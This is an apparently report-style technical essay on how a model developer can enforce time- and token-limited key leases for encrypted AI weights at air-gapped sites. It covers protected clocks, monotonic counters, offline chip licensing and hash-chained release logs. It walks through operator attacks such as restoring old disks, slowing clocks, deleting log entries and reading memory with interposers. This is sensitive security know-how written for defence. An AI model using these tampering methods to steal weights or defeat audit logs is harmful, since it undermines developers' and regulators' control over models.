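Any limit on how long a revoked machine can keep its key assumes that the machine loses the key when its lease ends. The developer chooses the length of the lease, but the site operator sets the server's clock, controls its power and can copy its disks. A 14-day lease therefore lasts 14 days only if something at the site can measure time without relying on the operator.

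### Five lifetimes

A key release involves several items with separate lifetimes, and a short limit on one does little to limit the others. In Red Hat's sample configuration for Trustee, an attestation result is valid for 5 minutes. In the procedure for disconnected sites, administrators create two certificates for the broker, one for encrypted connections and one for signing attestation results, and both last 365 days.

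| Item | How long it lasts | What its end prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation result | 5 minutes in Red Hat's sample | Using that result to request a key |
| Broker's certificates | 365 days in Red Hat's procedure | New key releases, until someone replaces the certificates |
| Temporary key that wraps the data key for delivery | Until the virtual machine stops | Opening that wrapped copy |
| Data key | As long as anyone keeps a copy | It has no end of its own |
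| Readable weights in memory | Until the virtual machine stops or erases them | Running the model |

A virtual machine that presents its attestation result in the fourth minute gets the data key and can then run the model for months. Cutting the result's time limit to one minute would give a thief less time to use a stolen result, but the weights would stay in memory just as long. Only the software inside the virtual machine can end that run when the lease expires.

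The 365-day certificates can cause an unplanned outage when they expire. In Red Hat's procedure, the site signs them itself, so its staff can make new ones in minutes. With a sealed broker, the developer may have certified the verifier's key during installation, in which case the site needs a new certificate from the developer. If nobody brings one before the old one expires, models that are already running continue, but none can restart.

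After a data key is stolen, changing keys reliably protects only weights that the developer hasn't shipped yet. Replacing the key store's wrapping key takes moments because only the 32-byte data key has to be re-encrypted, but a thief who already has the data key doesn't need the wrapped copy. The developer can also encrypt the weights again under a new data key, which for a 500-gigabyte model means shipping another disk, but the old encrypted file still opens with the old key. If the thief has the key but not the encrypted file, destroying every copy of that file would help, but the developer can't check that the site has destroyed its backups.

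### Challenges, timestamps and epoch identifiers

Before renewing a lease, a broker needs recent evidence, because old evidence may describe a machine that has since changed. The IETF's *RFC 9334* gives three ways to show that evidence is recent.

The first is a challenge, in which the verifier sends a nonce and the machine signs it. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) calls this the common method today. It works at an air-gapped site that has a local verifier, and the two machines don't need synchronized clocks.

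A nonce shows that the signature is new, but the facts the signature covers may be older. AMD's processor computes the launch digest once, while the image loads. When a virtual machine renews its lease after 60 days, the signature therefore covers a new nonce and a 60-day-old digest. In TDX, a similar measurement becomes final before the virtual machine runs, but the virtual machine can add later measurements to four registers (Intel, 2025). A renewal can show that the approved image is still running on the expected chip, but it wouldn't reveal that an attacker had exploited a bug in that image last week.

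With timestamps, the machine signs the current time along with its evidence, and the verifier rejects evidence older than a set limit. This requires both sides to have trustworthy clocks that agree. The IETF notes that many TEEs can only read an untrusted clock outside the TEE.

The third method uses epoch identifiers. A distributor regularly sends a new identifier, and each machine includes the latest one in its evidence. Only the distributor needs a clock, and its messages can reach a site over an inbound one-way link. But the operator can drop or delay them. Dropping them holds the machine in a past epoch, and according to the IETF, protections that detect missing or reordered messages can't stop a delay. A machine without its own clock can't detect that the next identifier is overdue.

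The same problem affects every signed date that enters the site. When a sealed broker loads an Intel status file issued on 7 October, the file shows that the current date is 7 October or later, and the broker should reject any earlier date from then on. The file doesn't show whether it was issued an hour or three months before it was loaded. Imports can move the site's date forward, but the site needs its own way to measure the time between them.

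The virtual machine's request for a lease is a better point to start counting from, because the developer can only reply after the request is made. Suppose the developer grants 14 days and the courier's round trip takes three. If the virtual machine counts from its request, 11 days remain when the reply arrives. If it counted from the reply's arrival, an operator could hold the reply for 60 days and still get the full 14-day lease. Counting from the request shortens the lease by a few days at honest sites, but it gives the operator no reason to delay the reply.

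### Clocks that the operator can and can't set

An administrator can change the host's clock with one command. A virtual machine that takes the date from the host, or from a time server inside the site, gets whatever date the operator chooses.

Intel used to offer a clock closer to what an air-gapped site needs. *SvTPM* (2019) describes a protected clock that programs in SGX could read even on an offline machine. It returned the seconds since a reference point together with a nonce, and a program could trust the elapsed time as long as the nonce hadn't changed. SGX's trusted-time function has been obsolete since 2020, according to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025).

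Confidential virtual machines have a protected version of the processor's time-stamp counter (TSC), a register that rises at a fixed rate. In an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor can shift or rescale the value the guest reads. On TDX, the guest's counter starts at zero when the host creates the virtual machine, according to the Intel specification quoted in *Mark TSC reliable*, a discussion among Linux developers. Nakajima, an Intel engineer, explained that the TDX module keeps the offset in protected memory. If the host changes the processor's own adjustment register, the next attempt to run the virtual machine fails with an error. The hardware counter should also keep rising while the host pauses the virtual machine, so pausing wouldn't extend a lease.

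The host chooses the frequency of the TDX guest's counter, anywhere between 100 MHz and 10 GHz. If the lease software assumed 2 GHz and the host had chosen 100 MHz, a 14-day lease would last 280 days. The software therefore has to get the frequency from the TDX module and never from the host.

AMD's equivalent is Secure TSC. The host sets the counter's frequency when it creates the virtual machine (Linux Plumbers Conference, *Secure TSC for AMD SEV SNP guests*, 2023) and can't change it after launch (Dadhania, *Add Secure TSC support for SNP guests*). A site may lack this protection, because both the guest's and the host's software must support it. In *Support protected TSC*, a Linux discussion from October 2024, one participant thought that a guest without the new patches still read a counter emulated by the hypervisor. Christopherson was still discussing the host's part in August 2025 (*Enable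 Secure TSC for SEV-SNP*). The developer's image should refuse to start the model if Secure TSC is off.

Ordinary inaccuracy matters much less than tampering. *Use TSC_FACTOR for Secure TSC frequency calculation* (Dadhania, 2025) found that the frequency reported to AMD guests was typically about 0.2 percent off, and changed Linux to correct for it. Without the correction, a 14-day lease would be wrong by about 40 minutes. These protections cover only software, so an operator who tampers with the oscillator on the motherboard could presumably still slow the counter.

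Triad builds a trusted clock from several machines, whose TEEs compare clocks with one another and calibrate their counters against a remote time server. Bettinger and colleagues rebuilt it and showed that one operator could slow a machine's clock by delaying selected replies. Their version compares an immediate reply with one that the server sends after waiting a second. If the operator delayed every one-second reply by another 0.1 seconds, the clock would run about 10 percent slow and a 14-day lease would last 15.4 days.

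*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) makes this attack harder by measuring over a much longer period, such as 100 seconds, and making only small corrections. The design tolerates malicious hosts as long as they make up less than half of the cluster, but at a customer's site the operator controls every host.

Servers often also have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own clock. Bettinger and colleagues note that an attacker can misconfigure this clock to run up to 32.5 percent fast or slow. At the slowest setting, a 14-day lease timed by this clock would last almost 21 days.

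An HSM with a battery-backed clock inside its tamper-resistant case is a better choice for an air-gapped site. The broker would send a nonce with its request for the time and accept only a signed reply. To stop the operator from delaying that reply, the broker can time the exchange on its own protected counter and discard any reply that takes more than, say, a second.

Somebody still has to set the HSM's clock. *SoK: State of the time* (2025), a survey of digital clocks, finds that trusted timing services for TEEs don't include secure synchronisation with an outside source. If the operator's security officer can adjust that clock, the operator controls the lease again. The developer should set the clock during installation and choose an HSM that doesn't let local staff turn it back.

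| Clock or counter | After a reboot | If the server goes to sleep | If someone restores an old disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's clock | Shows whatever time the operator sets | Shows whatever time the operator sets | Shows whatever time the operator sets |
| Guest's protected counter | Starts again at zero | On TDX, the virtual machine is lost | Keeps counting but can't detect the old lease record |
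| HSM's clock | Keeps time | Keeps time | Keeps time |
| HSM's monotonic counter | Keeps its number | Keeps its number | Exposes the old lease record |

The TDX entry for sleep comes from *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* in the Linux kernel documentation. When a server suspends to memory or enters a deeper sleep state, the hardware resets TDX and permanently destroys every TDX virtual machine. Linux therefore doesn't allow suspending to memory or hibernating while TDX is on.

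### Running hours and calendar dates

The guest's counter is enough if the developer runs the key broker and the data key exists only in memory. A reboot resets the counter, but it also erases the key, so the site has to contact the developer before the model can run again. A sealed broker is harder because it has to store the lease in a way that survives a power cut.

Suppose the broker is allowed to release and renew keys for 336 running hours, or 14 days. It counts these hours with its protected counter and saves the number left to disk. On day 13, 24 hours are left. The operator shuts the broker down, restores the disk from day 1 and has 336 hours again. This is the old-disk attack on signed policies, applied to a lease, and the same defense stops it if the broker numbers each saved balance with a monotonic counter.

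The broker should deduct each hour in advance. It writes the lower balance to disk, raises the counter and only then allows the next hour. If it deducted afterwards, an operator could cut the power after 59 minutes of every hour and never use up the lease. An honest site loses at most an hour at each power cut. As with policy updates, writing to disk before raising the counter keeps a crash from looking like an attack. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes this problem.

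Hourly deductions raise the counter 8,760 times a year, so it has to withstand frequent writes. *CRISP* (2024) reports that counters in TPMs are slow and wear out early, and that replay-protected memory in eMMC storage chips lasts much longer. Some HSMs also have counters, and *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) cites the documentation for one made by Thales. An HSM also helps when a spare broker takes over, because both brokers can use the same counter. With a counter built into one server, staff would have to move its value along with the saved balance. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) proposes TALOS, which does this for SGX programs and halts a migration if the value doesn't load correctly.

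This method limits running time but can't enforce a calendar date. If the operator switches the broker off with 24 hours left, those hours are still available a year later. That may be acceptable when the lease limits how much a customer can use the model, but it's worse when the developer wants a flawed machine out of service by a certain day.

If the HSM has a trustworthy clock, the developer can remove this weakness by writing an end date into the lease. Restoring an old disk gains the operator nothing, since an older lease has an earlier end date. The broker still needs a monotonic counter for policies, but no longer for leases.

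### Counting tokens instead of days

A lease can also limit work. The inference server already counts tokens, so it can deduct them from a budget and stop at zero. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second produces 864 million a day. Over 14 days that comes to

10,000 × 86,400 × 14 = 12,096,000,000,

or about 12.1 billion tokens. A developer could grant either 14 days or 12.1 billion tokens, and at full speed both would run out at the same moment.

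If the first limit relies on the host's clock, the operator can set the clock back 13 days on day 13, and the server again has 14 days left. The operator can repeat this forever. With the token budget, the server has produced 11.2 billion tokens by day 13. Setting the clock back doesn't change that number, and the remaining 864 million run out a day later.

| What happens at the site | 14 days on the host's clock | 12.1 billion tokens |
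|---|---|---|
| The server runs at full speed | Ends on day 14 | Ends on day 14 |
| The operator sets the clock back 13 days on day 13 | Ends on day 27, or never if repeated | Ends on day 14 |
| The server runs at a tenth of full speed | Ends on day 14 | Ends on day 140 |
| A faster server produces 20,000 tokens a second | Ends on day 14 | Ends on day 7 |
| The operator restores the disk from day 1 | No gain | Starts again, unless a monotonic counter exposes the old record |

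A token budget is a poor substitute for a deadline at a quiet site, as the third case shows. It also doesn't protect the weights themselves, because a thief can read them from memory without generating any tokens. Anyone who can send requests to the model can use up the budget, including a careless employee with a faulty script. A customer that depends on the model would want a reserve for busy periods, which would loosen the limit. The budget should also cover the tokens that the model reads, or a user could have it process long documents while using almost none of the budget.

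The developer can combine the two limits and stop the model at whichever comes first. T3E, an earlier SGX design that Bettinger and colleagues discuss, links the limits more closely by allowing only a fixed number of uses of each timestamp it takes from a TPM. An operator who delays the next timestamp therefore slows the program down.

A model server could do the same with an HSM's clock. Each reading would allow 600,000 tokens, one minute's work at full speed. If the operator blocked the HSM's replies, the model would stop after using up the current reading's tokens. Bettinger and colleagues object that the right number of uses is hard to choose because demand varies. At 100 tokens a second, 600,000 tokens would last 100 minutes. That would be too imprecise for timing financial trades but acceptable for a lease measured in weeks.

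Work budgets also make an inbound one-way link more useful. Each day, the developer could send a signed licence for 864 million tokens. If the licences stopped, the model could run only until it had used the tokens already licensed, and the site wouldn't need a clock to enforce this limit.

### Offline licensing for AI chips

Work budgets of this kind first appeared in offline licensing, the proposal to disable AI chips that lack a regulator's licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes how a firmware version would work:

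1. The regulator signs a small file that contains a chip's identifier, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The example in the paper allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 GHz would use up in under eight days.
2. The chip checks the signature and its own identifier, and accepts the licence only if its number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the number in memory that the owner can't rewrite, and adds the cycles to its meter.
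4. The meter falls as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie chose clock cycles because they track time in use more closely than other measures of work do, and every AI chip can count them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests operations or memory transfers as alternatives.

The weak point is the record of used licences. If it is kept in ordinary flash memory, an owner could reload the old contents and use a licence again. Petrie prefers fuses, which the chip can burn but never restore, though a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and one fuse per licence, a chip that has to last five years can use one licence every 18 days. The unused part of a licence disappears when the chip loses power, so restarts use up fuses too. A server that restarts six times a year would use 30 of the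 100 fuses on restarts over the five years.

Petrie's 2025 design replaces the record with a nonce. It would put thousands of small security blocks inside each chip. Each block would check its own licences and control some necessary part of the chip's work. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits they control.

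Several parts of these designs carry over to model weights. A token licence should name the machine, include a number that only rises, and deduct work before the machine does it. The check should be part of a step the server can't skip, such as starting each batch of requests. A site with several servers needs one shared balance, or the operator could start eight virtual machines and use the same licence eight times. The sealed broker can keep the balance and hand out 100 million tokens at a time, which lasts a server a little under three hours at full speed.

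A site that seldom runs the model could also stockpile unused licences and keep running it long after the developer stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators require proof that earlier licences were used before issuing more. An air-gapped site would have to send that proof by courier, and a site with only an inbound link couldn't send it at all. In that case, the developer can at least limit the stockpile by issuing fewer licences.

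The two kinds of licence have different aims, however. Petrie wants to prevent unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more, so an attack that unlocks a handful at great expense hardly matters. A thief who wants a model's weights needs to succeed only once, on one server. After that, the thief can run the copy on chips that don't require a licence, and no licence on the original server can prevent it.

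*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would let a chip slow down severely instead of stopping when its allowance runs out. For a hospital or a ship, a model running at a tenth of its speed is better than none, and staff have time to obtain a renewal. But the weights stay in memory while the chip runs slowly, so the slowdown is useful for billing but does not protect the weights from theft.

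### Restarting after a power cut

The developer also has to decide whether the data key may survive a loss of power. If the key exists only in memory, every restart requires contact with a broker. If the virtual machine seals the key to the processor, as a sealed broker does with its stored keys, the model can restart from the server's own disk.

The virtual machine should seal the lease record with the key. At each restart, before it starts the model, it should compare the record with the monotonic counter and check that the lease has time or tokens left. Without these checks, the operator could keep restarting from the same file for as long as the server worked, because the sealing key doesn't expire.

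| | Key only in memory | Key sealed to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Restart after a power cut | Requires a broker | Takes minutes, with no outside contact |
| A refusal by the developer takes effect | At the next restart or when the lease ends | When the lease ends |
| What the lease needs | The guest's protected counter | A monotonic counter, and a trusted clock for calendar dates |
| Old copies of the disk | Contain no usable key | Contain a key that the same chip and image can open |

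Sealing may not be available on every TDX server, because Intel's specification lists it as an optional feature of the TDX module. A site whose module doesn't support it has to keep the key in an HSM or on another machine.

Batteries can postpone the problem, but an operator can't suspend a TDX server to make them last, because that would destroy the virtual machine and its key. The server has to stay on or shut down completely.

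An air-gapped site can limit sealing to the broker. The serving machines then keep the data key only in memory and request it from the broker after each restart. Only the broker needs the HSM's clock and counter. A site that can reach the developer within minutes doesn't need a sealed key unless it has to keep running when its link is down.

### What remains after a lease ends

When a lease ends, the developer's software should erase the data key and the readable weights and then stop. It can do so only if it's running, and the host decides when a virtual machine runs. An operator could pause the virtual machine a minute before the lease ends and keep it paused. The protected counter would show that the lease had expired as soon as the virtual machine ran again, but until then the weights would stay in the server's memory. Someone with an interposer could attack them there for as long as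 the power lasted.

Even if the software erases its own copy, another copy may exist. Anyone who captured the data key or the readable weights during the lease still has them after it ends.

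## What the developer can learn when contact resumes

Suppose a site with a sealed broker regains contact after 90 days. The developer sends each server a new nonce, and each returns evidence that passes every check. The developer now knows that genuine chips are running approved software on day 90, but not what happened on day 62. Staff could have shut down a server that day, fitted an interposer, restarted the approved image, copied the weights and later removed the interposer, without changing the evidence returned on day 90.

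Some claims in the evidence do cover the time since the last boot. IETF's *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, a standard format for evidence, defines claims for uptime in seconds and the number of times the machine has booted. It also distinguishes between debugging being off now and having been off since boot. If a server has been up for 12 days, "disabled since boot" covers only the last 12 of the 90 days.

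The boot count covers the whole time the link was closed. If it rose from 14 to 17, the server restarted three times, and the developer can ask why. The count has to be stored where it survives a power cut, so an operator could restore an old value unless a monotonic counter protects it. The developer's image would also have to add any of these claims that the processor's report lacks.

### A log of key releases

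To learn more about the period without contact, the developer needs records made during that period. If the developer runs the key broker, it already has a record of every key release. If the site operator runs the broker, the operator's administrators can edit the log. A sealed broker can keep a log that the operator stores but can't alter without detection.

NVIDIA lists what attestation and key-release events should contain: the virtual machine's identity, image version, measurement, policy version, decision, time, verifier and reason for any failure. Prompts, keys and confidential model names stay out, which makes the log easier to export from a classified site. The list doesn't include a way to detect missing events, so the developer has to add three items: an entry number, a hash and the broker's signature. The hash of entry *n* is

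h(n) = H(n ‖ event ‖ h(n−1)),

which links each entry to the one before. The broker writes the entry and raises a monotonic counter before it sends the key, so a crash can't produce a release without an entry.

In this example, the developer's last copy of the log ended at entry 40. The broker then adds five entries, all under policy 7 and with the broker itself as verifier:

| Entry | Day | Machine | Image | Decision | Reason for failure |
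|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 3 | Server 2 | Version 5 | Released | None |
| 42 | 17 | Server 5 | Version 5 | Released | None |
| 43 | 18 | Server 5 | Unknown | Refused | Measurement not approved |
| 44 | 40 | Server 5 | Version 5 | Released | None |
| 45 | 62 | Server 2 | Version 5 | Released | None |

Staff delete entry 43 to hide its record of an attempt to start an unapproved image. Entry 44 still contains the hash of entry 43, which doesn't match entry 42. Staff can't correct entry 44 because they don't have the broker's signing key. The developer learns that an entry from between day 17 and day 40 is missing, but not what it contained.

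They also want to hide the restart on day 62, when they fitted the interposer. On day 63 they restore a copy of the broker's disk from day 41, in which the log ends at entry 44. The log's hashes are all correct. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system with a similar log, points out that cutting entries off the end of a valid chain leaves a shorter valid chain. The counter exposes the change because it still stands at 45.

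| What staff do | Do the hashes reveal it? | Does the counter reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete entry 43 | Yes | Yes, one entry is missing |
| Replace entry 43 with a harmless entry | Yes | No |
| Restore the disk from day 41 | No | Yes |
| Copy the weights from server 2's memory | No | No |

The broker refuses to start from the old disk, but if staff then put the current disk back, the log shows no sign of the attempt. A second counter, for refused starts, would record it. Staff could also remove entry 45 only from the copy of the log they give the courier. The developer should therefore ask for the first counter's current value, signed together with a new nonce.

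In *AMORT-V1*, Das, Agendia and colleagues (2026) tested similar safeguards on five small computers running industrial-control software, restoring old state 150 times. Without a hardware counter, the devices reused 19,200 report numbers. With a counter in a TPM, the devices detected the old state every time. An early version of the protocol recorded only the range of report numbers, and one test attack defeated it by substituting one report for another. A release log therefore needs both the hashes and the counter.

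The broker should also store each machine's signed evidence with its entry. On reconnection, the developer can check that evidence again with newer vendor data and find keys that were released to machines whose firmware had flaws not yet known at the time. If eight servers renew their leases daily, the broker makes about 3,000 entries a year. At 132 kilobytes of evidence each, they take up about 400 megabytes, which a courier can carry on a disk.

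A site that won't let the log leave may still agree to export the last hash and the number of entries, about 40 bytes in all. A cleared inspector can later read the log on site and use those two values to confirm that nobody has changed those entries since the export.

### Putting dates on past records

The hashes fix the order of the entries, but their dates are only as reliable as the broker's clock. Fuchs, Birkholz and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation*, an IETF draft that expired in 2023, describe how to date evidence about past states with a TPM:

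1. The TPM signs its tick count, which rises at a steady rate while the chip has power.
2. The machine sends a hash of that count to a time-stamping service, which returns it with a signed time.
3. The TPM signs a second tick count together with the reply. The service's time must fall between the two counts, so anyone can convert later counts into dates.

The TPM then signs regular records with a key that works only while the measured software stays the same. Each record shows which software was running at a known time. Fuchs and colleagues suggest about one record a minute for audit logs, or 129,600 over 90 days.

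The tick count can reset when the machine loses power, and the machine then needs the time-stamping service again. An air-gapped site would have to run that service itself, for example on an HSM whose clock local staff can't change.

### Inventories and seals

A hardware inventory can reveal missing or changed parts. NVIDIA's configuration template already includes the server model, the versions of its BIOS and management firmware, the processor model, and the model and number of GPUs. The developer should add the identifier of each chip and the serial number of each memory module, because staff could otherwise swap identical parts unnoticed.

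When the site reconnects, every processor on the developer's approved list should produce new attestation evidence. A processor that doesn't may have failed, or someone may be extracting its keys in a laboratory. In either case, the developer should remove the processor from the list and ask to see it.

Seals can reveal that someone opened a server, which neither the log nor the counters record directly, but staff may have replaced a broken seal with a matching one. The developer can make this harder by photographing each seal's number and surface pattern at installation. Since legitimate repairs also break seals, an inspector should compare each broken seal with the repair records and the restarts in the log.

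### Checkpoints linked to an earlier challenge

*A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) proposes a more continuous record. The system is meant to prove that a person typed a document, and it treats the computer's owner as the likely cheat. A program inside Intel SGX monitors the typing and seals a signed checkpoint every 30 seconds. If the link fails, the program keeps making checkpoints and sends them in order when contact returns.

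Each checkpoint depends on the one before, and the first depends on the verifier's nonce:

s(0) = Argon2id(nonce)
s(i+1) = Argon2id(s(i) ‖ input)

Argon2id is a hash function designed to be slow and to use a lot of memory. The input describes the latest typing. Condrey argues that offline checkpoints are trustworthy as to time under three conditions, which a model server meets only in part:

| Condition | Does it hold for a model server? |
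|---|---|
| Remote attestation established the nonce before the link was lost | Yes, the developer can do this during installation |
| The chain of hashes is unbroken | Only until the first restart |
| Each checkpoint contains enough unpredictable human behaviour | No, because nobody is typing a document |

**Restarts.** Condrey's program can resume from its last sealed checkpoint and add a marker for the gap. But the paper's availability model requires a new session after any offline crash, because the owner could restore old sealed state. A new session needs a new nonce from the verifier, so if a server loses power on day 20 of a 90-day offline period, its chain can't cover the remaining 70 days. With a monotonic counter to detect restored old state, the server could safely resume the same chain with a visible gap.

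**Human input.** The typing prevents the owner from preparing checkpoints in advance. The slow hash function can't do this alone, because a checkpoint took only 63 milliseconds to compute in Condrey's tests. Ninety days at two checkpoints a minute is 259,200 checkpoints, so someone who controlled the program's timer and knew every input could produce the whole chain in about four and a half hours.

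Users' prompts are a poor substitute for typing because the operator's staff can choose them. The processor's random numbers are unpredictable but available instantly, so they wouldn't slow the chain down. If the site has an inbound one-way link, the developer could send a new random value each day for the server to include. Nobody could then compute the checkpoints for day 60 before that day's value existed, though staff could still compute them later.

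A confidential virtual machine can use its protected time-stamp counter instead and include the reading in each checkpoint. The chain would then show that the approved software kept running for a known time after its last start. It wouldn't rule out that someone had read the server's memory. Condrey assumes that the TEE works correctly, tested the design on only one Intel server, and has not yet measured how much it leaks through side channels.

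*Contextual Chain* (Kim, 2026) takes another approach to the same problem. Two devices continually add events they have both observed to a stored state, and an outsider who missed some of those events can't answer a later challenge in time. But a silent site shares no events with the developer, and the method wouldn't put the operator at a disadvantage because the operator has seen everything that happened there.

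### Thefts that leave no entry

An interposer reads memory without sending the broker a request, so the broker has nothing to record. The log may show the restart needed to install it, as entry 45 does, but that entry looks like the entry for any other restart. Das and colleagues exclude physical key extraction and attacks on running memory from their threat model.

A thief who uses a stolen attestation key may leave evidence in the broker's records. If a laptop uses the key to impersonate server 5, the broker records a release to server 5. The developer might then find four releases after startup but only three restarts in that server's boot count. Staff can remove this discrepancy by restarting the real server on the same day.

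If a thief extracts the broker's signing key, the log loses most of its value. The thief can replace entry 43 with a harmless one, recalculate the later hashes and sign everything again. The log still has five entries, so it also matches the counter.

A method from the cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey limits this damage. The broker authenticates each entry with a different key, derives the next key from the current one, and erases the current one. The developer knows the first key and can recompute the rest. A thief who breaks in on day 50 can forge later entries but can't change entries 41 to 44. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging AI agents, relies on the same boundary between entries made before and after a compromise. *Accountability of Things* (2023) notes that an attacker can still cut entries off the end of such logs, so the broker also needs the counter.

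Old copies of the broker's disk also weaken this protection. A copy from day 1 contains that day's key, sealed to the same chip and image. If staff start the broker from that copy and read its memory before it checks the counter, they can recover the old key and rewrite everything recorded since then.

### Renew, inspect, change keys or stop

The developer has to decide what to do next with incomplete information. It has four main choices, which it can combine:

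| Choice | What it can still achieve | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Renew the lease | Keeps the model running and brings in new policies and revocation data | Recover weights that someone has copied |
| Demand an inspection | May find broken seals, missing parts or equipment left in place | Find an interposer that staff removed weeks ago |
| Issue new keys | Protects future weights and future log entries, if the hardware is sound | Stop an old data key from opening old files |
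| Send no further models | Keeps later models away from this site | Affect a stolen copy of the current model |

The developer can reasonably renew the lease if the log is complete, the boot counts match it, and every approved chip responds. A theft could still have occurred despite these checks, but refusing to renew wouldn't undo it. If a restart is unexplained, the developer can grant a short lease, perhaps 14 days, while an inspector travels to the site. The contract has to include the right to inspect, because the operator has little reason to grant it after a dispute begins.

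A missing entry is more serious because it suggests tampering or a failed disk. The broker writes each entry to the release log before it releases the key, so a crash shouldn't leave a gap. In Das and colleagues' design, by contrast, a crash can lose reports that the system hasn't yet committed, and two interrupted sessions in their tests lost 22 and 34 reports. If an entry is missing from the release log, the developer should inspect the site and replace the broker and its signing key before sending another data key.

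If an attacker can read a server's memory, a new key sent to that server is no safer than the old one. Before issuing new keys, the developer should therefore have the site replace the suspect hardware and then update the list of approved chips.

Withholding further models from the site is the only way to protect them without relying on the site's hardware. The developer can do this and still renew the lease for the current model. If it also ends the lease, the operator loses its main reason to keep sending logs and admitting inspectors.
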